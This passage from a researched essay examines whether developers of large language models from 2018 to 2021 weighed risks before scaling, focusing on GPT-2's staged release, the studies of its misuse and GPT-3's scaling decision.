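# Did developers of large language models weigh the risks before scaling up, 2018 to 2021?

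## What scaling meant between 2018 and 2021, and what counts as weighing its risks

A large language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple arithmetic, that has learned from a large amount of text to predict missing or following words. A model that predicts the next word can also write by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Between 2018 and 2021 the largest of these models grew more than four thousandfold. Their developers, mostly large technology companies and the laboratories they owned or funded, had to decide how big to make each new model. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked "whether enough thought has been put into the potential risks" of building them. It is not obvious what would settle that question, because a developer may have thought hard about who should use a finished model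 and not at all about whether to build it, or the reverse.

### Parameters, data and compute

A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine each prediction. They start out random. During training, the program predicts a word that the developers already know, compares the prediction with the correct word, and shifts every parameter slightly to make the correct word more probable. It repeats this over billions of words. The final values are called the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model or alter it by training it further.

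OpenAI's GPT models learned to predict the next word from the words before it. Google's BERT learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked out 15 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage, hid most of them and trained the network to restore the originals. In both cases, prediction was a means to performing other tasks. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the first GPT on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then adapted it with a short second round of training to tasks such as answering school exam questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The adapted model beat the previous best result on 9 of 12 tasks. Because a model of this kind has no fixed use, anyone assessing its possible harms in advance has to consider applications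 that other people will choose.

Scaling means increasing the parameters, the training text and the training compute together. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), which implies about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly 14,000 times the 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reported for the larger of its translation models. That paper introduced the Transformer, the design that all the later models share. From 2020 developers could also use scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from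 its size, data or compute, to estimate the gain from a bigger run before paying for it.

Larger models were not always trained on more text. GPT-3 had sixteen times as many parameters as Google's T5 but was trained on less text, 570 gigabytes compared with 745, according to figures that Bender and colleagues collected.

### Why the Transformer made larger models practical

Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, which work through a text in order. Such a network can't compute its internal state at word 500 until it has computed the state at word 499, so developers couldn't speed up this sequence by using more chips.

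The Transformer drops the chain. Each position in the text produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies the query at one position with the keys at every position, which yields a score for how relevant each of them is. It turns the scores into proportions that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

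$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of the whole passage, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The rows can be calculated independently, so graphics chips (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once, can process the whole passage in parallel during training. But attention compares every position with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the passage's length. For sentences of ordinary length, the parallelism was worth the extra computation. The larger translation model trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat the best published results for English-to-German translation.

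The growth in model size depended on performance gains as well as speed. Bender and colleagues point out that Transformers kept improving with more parameters and more text, while extra parameters brought no noticeable gain to the recurrent networks of the time.

The next obstacle was memory. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, put the need at 20 bytes per parameter, because the hardware must hold the weights, the corrections to them and the running averages used to adjust those corrections. A model of 530 billion parameters thus takes more than 10 terabytes, and each of their GPUs held 80 gigabytes. At the chip maker Nvidia, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, had already split the matrices inside each layer across several GPUs, which exchanged partial results. This took them from a model of 1.2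 billion parameters on a single GPU to one of 8.3 billion on 512 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread over eight. Someone has to reserve the chips for a run that large, and that person could in principle have asked for a risk assessment first.

### The main models

The dates in the table are those on which each developer first described its model.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Access |
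|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | about 116 million | Public code |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 110 and 340 million | Open release |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Staged release |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Public code |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | up to 11 billion | Open release, with data |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | No open release |
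| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | API access |
| Switch-C | Google | January 2021 | 1,571 billion (sparse) | Weights public by 2022 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | No open release |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | No open release |

In an open release, anyone can download the weights. In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller versions first and larger ones later. With API access, users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-1, *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018), linked to the code. GPT-1 had about 116 million parameters, calculated from its twelve layers, each 768 numbers wide, and its vocabulary of some 40,000 tokens. Devlin and colleagues built the smaller version of BERT to match GPT-1 in size.

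The survey *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) dates a "gold rush" towards larger models to BERT's success. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3 as ten times the size of any previous "non-sparse" language model. That qualifier matters when reading the table.

A dense model, such as GPT-3, uses every parameter to process every token. Switch-C, described in *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), is sparse. It replaces one block in each layer with 2,048 alternatives, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only one of them. This allows a model to have many more parameters with almost no extra arithmetic, which was the purpose of the design. Switch-C has 143 times as many parameters as the largest T5 but does about a seventh of the arithmetic per sequence of text (890 billion FLOP, compared with 6.3 trillion).

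Parameter count does not track performance either. A sibling model with 395 billion parameters, but far more arithmetic per token, scored 89.6 on a reading-comprehension test, against 87.7 for Switch-C. The idle experts still have some value, since Switch-C predicted text slightly better than T5 after an equal number of training steps. Smith and colleagues thought it unclear whether sparse models use their parameters as efficiently as dense ones, and they called their own 530-billion-parameter model only the largest "monolithic" one. Plotting Switch-C on the same line as GPT-3 shows a ninefold jump in parameters in early 2021, but training compute made no such jump.

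### Training, publishing and giving access

Each row of the table results from three decisions: to train a model at a given size, to publish how it works, and to let certain people use it on certain terms. A developer can make these decisions separately and for different reasons.

AI researchers used to release their models along with their papers. Shevlane describes the routine in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work. They write up an experiment, a conference judges the paper on scientific merit, and the researchers put the code and trained model online so that others can check the result. The model is shared as scientific evidence, but anyone who downloads it can also use it. OpenAI began to separate publication from access, first by releasing GPT-2 in stages and then by publishing the method behind GPT-3 while keeping the weights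 private.

The decisions also differ in what they make irreversible. Training uses money and energy that cannot be recovered, and it fixes the text the model has learned from. Publishing the method helps other laboratories train a roughly equivalent model, even if the first developer withholds its weights. A developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, but if it keeps the model on its own servers, it can monitor users and cut off their access. A developer's choice between restricted access and open release is therefore poor evidence of whether it had doubts about training the model.

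Developers tended to publish only short reasons for a model's size. Devlin and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with GPT-1. Smith and colleagues continued the trend toward larger models, "compelled by the impressive qualitative performance improvements" that came with size. Neither reason concerns harm, though a technical paper may not be the place to look for that discussion.

### A test for having weighed the risks

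Four questions help to distinguish developers who weighed a risk from those who only knew of it. Did anyone examine the possible harms? Did they do so before training? Who were they? Could their findings have changed the model's size or stopped the run?

An examination sets out what could go wrong, for whom and how badly, which takes more than a sentence of concern. Who does the examining matters because researchers whose next paper depends on the training run will judge it differently from a separate team, and because a warning has little effect if its writer cannot reach the person who allocates the chips. Whether the examination could have stopped the run is the most informative question and the hardest to answer from outside. An examination that could only have changed the terms of access was a release assessment, however early it took place. A developer can meet the whole test and still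 go ahead, as long as someone could have stopped the run.

The data filtering for T5 resembles weighing the risks of scaling but doesn't count as it. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) removed every web page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms before training. This probably kept some ugly material out of the model, but they said they did it because such text was unlikely to help with their tasks. The filter also had no bearing on whether to train a model with 11 billion parameters.

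Tests of a finished model don't count as weighing the risks before scaling up to it, because they came after it was trained. Smith and colleagues included a study of social biases, DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), has a section on toxicity and bias, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 discusses what it might mean for society that readers struggled to tell the model's news articles from human ones. Such findings could still inform the training of the next model, as what OpenAI learned from GPT-2 in 2019 was available before GPT-3. An assessment made for one model's release can therefore also count as an assessment before training its successor, if someone considered it when choosing the successor's size.

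The objection that nobody can assess a model that does not exist yet has some merit. GPT-3 could perform a new task after a few examples in the user's request, an ability that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes as mostly absent in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion among experts who found it remarkable that such abilities emerge merely from scaling. Researchers at Stanford conceded in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that the field lacked a clear understanding of what these models could do.

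The objection is only partly right, however. GPT-3's average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, so smaller versions gave some indication of what a larger one would do. Developers could also examine the training text, the expected energy use and the plans for access before training began. It is fair to judge a developer on what it could have learned from this evidence, but not on what only the finished model revealed.

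### What the evidence can bear

Research papers are the fullest record, but researchers write them after the training run. They write for reviewers who judge scientific merit, typically in about eight pages for the big conferences, as Shevlane notes. They have little reason to record a meeting about whether to train a model at all, especially if the meeting changed nothing. Papers also change after they first appear. Fedus and colleagues posted theirs in January 2021 and announced in the 2022 version that all the trained models were available. A reader who took that version for the original would misdate the release.

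Interviews fill part of the gap. Shevlane drew on 42 interviews held between 2019 and 2021, when memories were fresh. But the people he spoke to already knew how the public had received GPT-2, and readers cannot tell whether anonymous interviewees witnessed the discussions they describe. Journalists' reconstructions share these weaknesses and are also prone to selection bias, because the people most willing to talk about a company have often left it or quarrelled with it.

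Unpublished company reviews are harder still to judge. If a company says a project passed an internal review but publishes neither the questions nor the answers, outsiders know that a procedure existed but cannot tell whether it could have stopped anything. A dated paper from before the training run can establish that an assessment happened. Without one, outsiders can conclude only that the public record contains no assessment, not that nobody thought about risk, because a document may be in an archive or people may have discussed the risks in person. The absence is somewhat more significant if the developer published everything else about the run, including details such as the learning rate.

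## GPT-2: OpenAI assesses a model it has already trained

A year before OpenAI announced GPT-2, its employees Jack Clark and Dario Amodei helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a long report by 26 authors on how people might use AI to do harm. The lead author, Miles Brundage, was then at Oxford and later joined OpenAI's policy team. The report counted as malicious any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It pointed out that other people often reproduce a new AI algorithm within days or weeks, and that researchers make this easier by publishing their code. It left open whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a finding for security reasons.

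OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory founded as a non-profit, soon gave a provisional answer. Its stated aim was to build artificial general intelligence, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". According to Shevlane, no other prominent laboratory was arguing this in public at the time. The report's open question and the sentence in the Charter both concern what a laboratory should do with a result it already has, not whether to produce it.

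### Why the model had 1.5 billion parameters

GPT-2 was a scaled-up GPT-1. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text and made it in four sizes, the largest about thirteen times as big as GPT-1. The methods were not new, so size was much of what the experiment tested. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) observed in OpenAI's final report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that larger models tend to write coherently more often. GPT-2 could also do reading-comprehension exercises without training on that task.

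Researchers at the software company Salesforce later estimated that training GPT-2 cost $250,000. That may have been too little to require high-level approval, a stage at which someone might have asked for a risk assessment.

Solaiman and colleagues explain that releasing the sizes one at a time let OpenAI use findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones. OpenAI could have applied the same reasoning to training, by studying how people might misuse a model of 355 million parameters before making one four times as big. Its reports describe this step-by-step approach only for release.

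### What staff discussed before the announcement

The fullest account of the internal discussion comes from Shevlane's interviews, especially with a senior member of OpenAI whom he calls Cameron. OpenAI developed GPT-2 in 2018, and people across the organisation tried it out by typing prompts. Cameron recalled asking colleagues whether they should worry about "deep fakes for text". Many were alarmed because the writing was so much better than anything they had seen from a language model. Some told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections in November 2018. Another interviewee connected the worry to misinformation on Facebook around the elections of 2016 and 2018.

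Concern grew as training continued and the model improved. Around December or January, Cameron used it in an airport to generate false stories about Theresa May and Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples to the company's internal chat and noted how many attempts each had taken, so that colleagues would not mistake a lucky result for a typical one. The posts made people much more alarmed.

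OpenAI withheld the model partly because it feared misuse, but also because Cameron and others wanted to set a precedent. He thought that laboratories had to start changing their publishing habits while doing so still seemed slightly ridiculous, or they would not be ready five years later, when it would matter. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's, and listed writing realistic, long articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that Google would soon be discussing the same capability without any unusual release policy, and that OpenAI had to go first if it wanted to shape the discussion.

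None of this, as Cameron told it, bore on the decision to train. Waiting until after the midterms and setting an example by withholding the model both made sense only if there was a model to release. Yet by his account, the first worrying samples appeared while training was still under way, when OpenAI could have stopped or settled for a smaller model. The discussions Cameron remembered were about release. But Shevlane was studying how laboratories share their work, so a conversation about whether to continue training could easily have gone unmentioned.

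OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 is the closest it came to publicly addressing whether to hold back from training. In it, Shevlane reports, OpenAI regretted that nobody could control research on generating text, images and video without slowing down AI as a whole. This could count as a reason for not holding back, but OpenAI published it after the model was finished.

### Four releases in nine months

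On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the smallest of the four models. It withheld the other three models, the training code and the dataset, citing the danger of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The original paper listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but the table below uses OpenAI's later count.

| Month in 2019 | Newly released size | Published with it |
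|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, the final report |

OpenAI worked out its staged release plan along the way, though in November it wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan". In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it first spoke of staged release in May. The research meant to guide the later stages was also slow to start. Cameron told Shevlane that in April a colleague on the policy team had frightened him by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to make good decisions.

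OpenAI sought outside help and named four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers would believe machine-written disinformation. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on prompts that would expose the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested statistical methods for detecting text generated by GPT-2.

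OpenAI's contract let these partners use the model only for the agreed project and barred them from passing it on. They had to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The contract tightly capped OpenAI's liability and left the partner's unlimited. Such terms may be reasonable for a model that the developer is trying to contain, but they also give the developer considerable power over the people who check its work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it after an unflattering finding.

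### The studies and their numbers

In their first experiment, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch used GPT-2 to continue the opening of a New York Times article and chose the most readable results. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time and those from the two larger versions around 75 per cent of the time, which was statistically similar to the figure for real Times articles. The gap was wider in another group of readers. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of them judged the synthetic articles credible and 83 per cent the real ones.

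The second experiment used no human editor, because a propagandist who wants volume will not read every draft. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from one sentence about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other extraneous text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity, each from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

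The average scores were 6.07 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for 774 million and 6.91 for 1.5 billion. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although 19 readers gave the largest a perfect score and only 14 gave one to the second largest. Some readers suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written the story. Others noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible. The models generated every story from the same sentence, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

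OpenAI wrote that the small gain in credibility made it more inclined to release the largest model. This safety argument has a weakness: if a developer compares each model only with the previous release, a series of small steps can add up to a large one without the developer ever refusing to release a model. The bigger jump had come with the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had released in August. In the post about that release, OpenAI also described itself as "generally more cautious about releasing language models" after the first Cornell results.

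The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, tested whether someone could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They collected texts from four ideologies: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works, and anarchist writings that included 22 issues of a magazine. Then they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each collection, training it further until it reproduced the vocabulary and style. They prompted each copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed the last sentence of its answer back in as a new prompt, did this three times and joined the pieces. This produced about 50 passages per copy.

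There is no accepted way to score ideology, so the researchers counted each copy's most distinctive words and used software to sort the passages by topic. The passages fell into clear ideological clusters, though they weren't perfectly consistent. The white supremacist copy produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one manifesto sets out arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them. The experiment established that fine-tuned GPT-2 could produce text that resembled its sources, but not that the text would have recruited anyone. The team was still planning a survey to test whether experts and ordinary readers could tell the generated text from real extremist writing.

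If websites could reliably filter out machine-written text, releasing the model would be less risky. OpenAI's first detector, based on the frequency of words and word pairs, classified text correctly 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model but only 74 per cent for the largest, in a test where guessing would score 50 per cent. Its November detector, a fine-tuned version of another language model, RoBERTa, was about 95 per cent accurate on text from the largest GPT-2.

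That accuracy was still far too low to be useful on its own. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accurate, because people write so much text. If a machine produced one text in every hundred, a 95 per cent detector that erred equally often on both kinds would flag about five human texts for every synthetic one it caught. Fine-tuning makes detection harder still. When the Middlebury team tried a detector from the Allen Institute for AI on their machine-generated propaganda, it missed most of the passages, though it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. The team thought that even a few flagged posts from one account could justify suspicion.

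To test for bias, OpenAI's staff gave the two largest models prompts about criminals, victims, police suspects and God, and sorted at least 100 continuations of each. The models usually made the criminal a man, described more sexual violence and domestic abuse when the victim was a woman, and associated God with Christianity. The only significant difference between the two sizes was that the larger one more often answered a Bengali prompt in Bengali or a related language, though often with characters that formed no words. Solaiman and colleagues called this work preliminary and noted that the field had no standard way to measure bias. They reported no results from the partnerships with Oregon and Texas, so two of the four partnerships had contributed no published findings to the case for releasing the full model.

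### Who followed OpenAI and who didn't

OpenAI could delay the spread of GPT-2 only if others who were able to build it also waited. In March 2019 it organised a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaigning organisations, to discuss this with researchers and corporate managers. The discussion was again about publishing, and the guests did not agree on whether companies should check papers for malicious applications during internal review before publication. One guest, a senior employee of a major industry laboratory who had recently designed its review process, left keen to look into adding such a check.

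OpenAI's policy researchers also worked on the theory of the problem. In July 2019 Amanda Askell, Brundage and Gillian Hadfield published a paper on cooperation in AI development, which Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* summarises. They modelled two companies, each of which can develop AI responsibly or cut corners. The first company should act responsibly if

$$p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,b_1 > p\,c_1 + (1-p)\,d_1$$

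where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the second company acting responsibly. The first company's payoff is $a_1$ if both act responsibly, $b_1$ if it alone does, $c_1$ if only its rival does, and $d_1$ if neither does. Being responsible alone may mean losing customers to a faster rival, which makes $b_1$ low. A company is then more likely to cooperate if it has good reason to trust the other. By the summary's account, the paper's idea of responsible development includes a willingness to change or abandon a project that endangers people. This goes further than the release policy for GPT-2, and OpenAI's own staff had put it in print before GPT-3 appeared.

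Several companies did cooperate, though they did not necessarily share OpenAI's assessment of the danger. Hugging Face, which was then building a conversational program, trained its own version of GPT-2 and announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that doing otherwise would have been unfair, given how much the company had borrowed. The Israeli company AI21 released only a version with 345 million parameters, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue, though it said the fake-news risk was overemphasised. Nvidia kept back the weights of the much larger Megatron-LM, and Cameron attributed this to fear of bad publicity.

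Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI chose a partial release. In late May, after about two months' work, they introduced Grover, a family of models similar to GPT-2 but trained on news. Given a headline and a web address, Grover would write a matching article. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team withheld the largest version from the public but gave it to researchers who asked by email, after the lead author, Rowan Zellers, had looked up their names. It also published the training code and a set of detectors, the best of which identified Grover's own text with 92 per cent accuracy.

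Zellers thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers would have no defence ready when someone hostile built one. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that access helped defenders but replied that it also enabled misuse and that no defence was impenetrable. Shevlane adds that a detector of machine-written text protects nobody unless websites run it and readers care about the result.

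In June, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Jack Clark, who headed OpenAI's policy team, called him and explained in more detail how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after talking to Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Buck argued that releasing this particular model would probably do little harm, but that AI researchers needed to get used to caution before they built something dangerous. Leahy did not want to become known as the first person to break a norm of caution, so he kept the model private. It later turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

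In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a model with 1.5 billion parameters online for anyone to download. Their model, OpenGPT-2, generally scored a little worse at predicting text than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest. In September, Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and codes for choosing the style of the output, such as that of an internet forum on conspiracy theories.

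Salesforce's researchers consulted the Partnership on AI before the release and wrote that its experts drew on values from across society. But Shevlane found that the Partnership's own staff gave them a list of questions, that its member organisations took no part, and that nobody there recommended the release. Salesforce answered the questions privately and kept the answers confidential.

### What replication cost and how long it took

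Estimates of the cost of copying GPT-2 vary a lot. Leahy valued the computing he used at about $43,000. Gokaslan and Cohen used about $500,000 worth, but that covered ten attempts, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000. Shevlane estimates $25,000 to $50,000. Google gave the students their computing free, so these costs were less of an obstacle than they appear.

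Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2 after about four to seven months. OpenAI waited nearly nine, so for roughly the last two months it was withholding something people could get elsewhere. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI also said publicly that it was completing the schedule to give later developers a full test case.

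### The objections

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed a few journalists before the announcement, and some academics complained that reporters got to try the model before they did. OpenAI was also moving away from its non-profit structure in 2019 and raising money. One critic remarked that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text by only 0.8 points, and joked that this must be what made it dangerous. The critic was right to question the model's novelty, but a word-prediction test is a poor measure of whether whole articles will convince readers, and the Cornell readers did find the larger models more credible. OpenAI's staff told Shevlane that they wanted to start a debate. He points out that a laboratory can hardly call its work dangerous without implying that it is impressive, so sceptics would probably have taken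 the warning as boasting whatever OpenAI's motives were.

The complaint about access was more damaging, because the restrictions led to some of the replications that undermined them. Zellers's group had applied to study GPT-2, but OpenAI offered them a demonstration of a smaller version that they could not alter, so they built Grover instead. Gokaslan and Cohen also began their copy after failing to get access.

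OpenAI replied that AI researchers were not the only experts it needed. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that these researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use the model to topple a government in East Africa. Solaiman and colleagues also noted that each additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely. A leak three years later supports their point. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access on its own servers. Even so, four partners were very few for a model with so many possible uses.

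Others thought the delay was futile. An assistant professor at New York University predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. A comparable public model took six months to appear, longer than he expected but still not long. Some people at OpenAI would have accepted a short delay, because they saw GPT-2 as practice for more capable models. That defence is difficult to test against the events of 2019, because even a failed delay would have counted as practice.

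### What the final report found about misuse

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised harassment. They divided possible offenders into three groups: people with few skills, people able to build a tool such as a spam program, and well-funded groups, such as government-sponsored ones. On the public forums they found talk about misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the first two groups posed a less immediate threat than OpenAI had supposed.

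They made no such claim about the third. Skilled groups don't plan their operations on public forums, and the report says that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. For most of the nine months, the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of visible misuse was weak evidence about what people would do with the largest.

Solaiman and colleagues also expected that language models would keep getting larger, that text from larger models would be harder to detect, and that misuse would take less skill as the tools improved. OpenAI published this forecast in November 2019, and six months later it described GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

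## GPT-3: OpenAI scales quickly and restricts access

OpenAI's researchers used a scaling law to help choose the size of GPT-3. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) presented the law in January, four months before OpenAI described the model.

### What the scaling law predicted

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on as many as 23 billion tokens of web text. They then measured each model's loss on text they had held back. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. The network's proportions, such as its depth and width, hardly mattered. Its size mattered a great deal, and for a model with $N$ parameters and plenty of training text the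 relation was

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

The constant $N_c$, about 8.8 × 10¹³, comes from fitting the curve to the measurements. $N$ leaves out the parameters that only encode the vocabulary and each token's position.

Because the exponent is so small, doubling a model's size lowers its loss by only about 5 per cent, and anyone who wants a large gain has to take a large step. The biggest GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as the biggest GPT-2. In the ratio of the two predicted losses, $N_c$ cancels:

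$$\frac{L(175\text{ billion})}{L(1.5\text{ billion})} = \left(\frac{1.5}{175}\right)^{0.076} \approx 0.70$$

The formula predicts that the loss will fall by about 30 per cent, from 2.30 to 1.60. At those losses, the smaller model would typically give the correct token a probability of one in ten, and the larger model one in five.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. They found that the best model size grew with compute to the power of 0.73 and the amount of text to the power of only 0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times as big but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of models as large as GPT-3 to this advice. OpenAI's researchers wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that they had followed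 it, training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is more than a hundred times the 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in an estimate for GPT-2 that Shevlane cites.

The forecast was an extrapolation, since no model behind the formula had more than 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening at the upper end of their curve, though they wrote that it must flatten eventually. Some researchers thought it already had. In 2020 one group of critics pointed out that a recent doubling of model size had raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. GPT-3 then beat the previous best LAMBADA result by 8 points without seeing any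 examples of the task, and its loss stayed close to the predicted curve. Both sides were arguing about whether scaling would work, not about whether it would cause harm.

A forecast of loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, and the second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time and other arithmetic problems less than a tenth of the time. The full model got every two-digit addition right and 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. No one would have expected that improvement from a smooth loss curve. Before the run, OpenAI had good reason to think it wouldn't waste its money, but it could tell little from the formula about what people would be able to do with the result. A model of intermediate size might have helped, but the series had none between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

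### The argument for going fast

The journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed Dario Amodei in 2019, describes the decision to scale up in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). In April 2019, OpenAI showed Bill Gates a somewhat enlarged GPT-2 to win his support for a Microsoft investment in the company. Amodei wanted a much larger increase in scale. Microsoft was about to supply a new supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100s, then the most powerful chips for training neural networks, and he proposed using all of them at once on a single model. Until then, researchers had considered a few dozen chips large-scale.

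OpenAI had only just warned the public about the dangers of GPT-2, and a much larger model might make them worse. By Hao's account, Amodei still argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and then delay releasing the model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed. The aim was to gain lead time, when only OpenAI would have the model and could presumably study it and make it safer before anyone less careful caught up.

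Many colleagues doubted that such a large run would work, and some argued that scaling up in smaller steps would be more measured, scientific and predictable. The other leaders backed Amodei for their own reasons. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted to test his belief in scaling Transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the boldest attempt possible.

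Amodei saw building a stronger model partly as a way to do safety research. In 2017 one of his teams began training AI systems on human preferences, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. He wanted to try the method on a language model good enough to hold a real conversation about human values, and GPT-1 was too weak for that.

Other sources support the outline of this account. According to Big Technology (2025), which interviewed Amodei and more than twenty people around him, OpenAI gave him 50 to 60 per cent of its compute for the project. The list of contributions in the GPT-3 paper credits him with designing and leading the research, Sutskever with early advocacy of scaling, and Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving. The researchers wrote that they trained on "part of" a Microsoft cluster, so the run may have used fewer chips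 than Amodei asked for. However, Hao published her version about six years after the discussions, and the argument may have been less tidy at the time.

### Whether this was a weighing of risk

The lead-time argument resembles a weighing of risks in some ways. It came before training, was based on a danger that OpenAI had described publicly, and directly concerned the model's size. It also involved comparing the risk that OpenAI would build a dangerous model with the risk that somebody else would do so first and release it carelessly. Most developers of the period are not on record as having considered this much.

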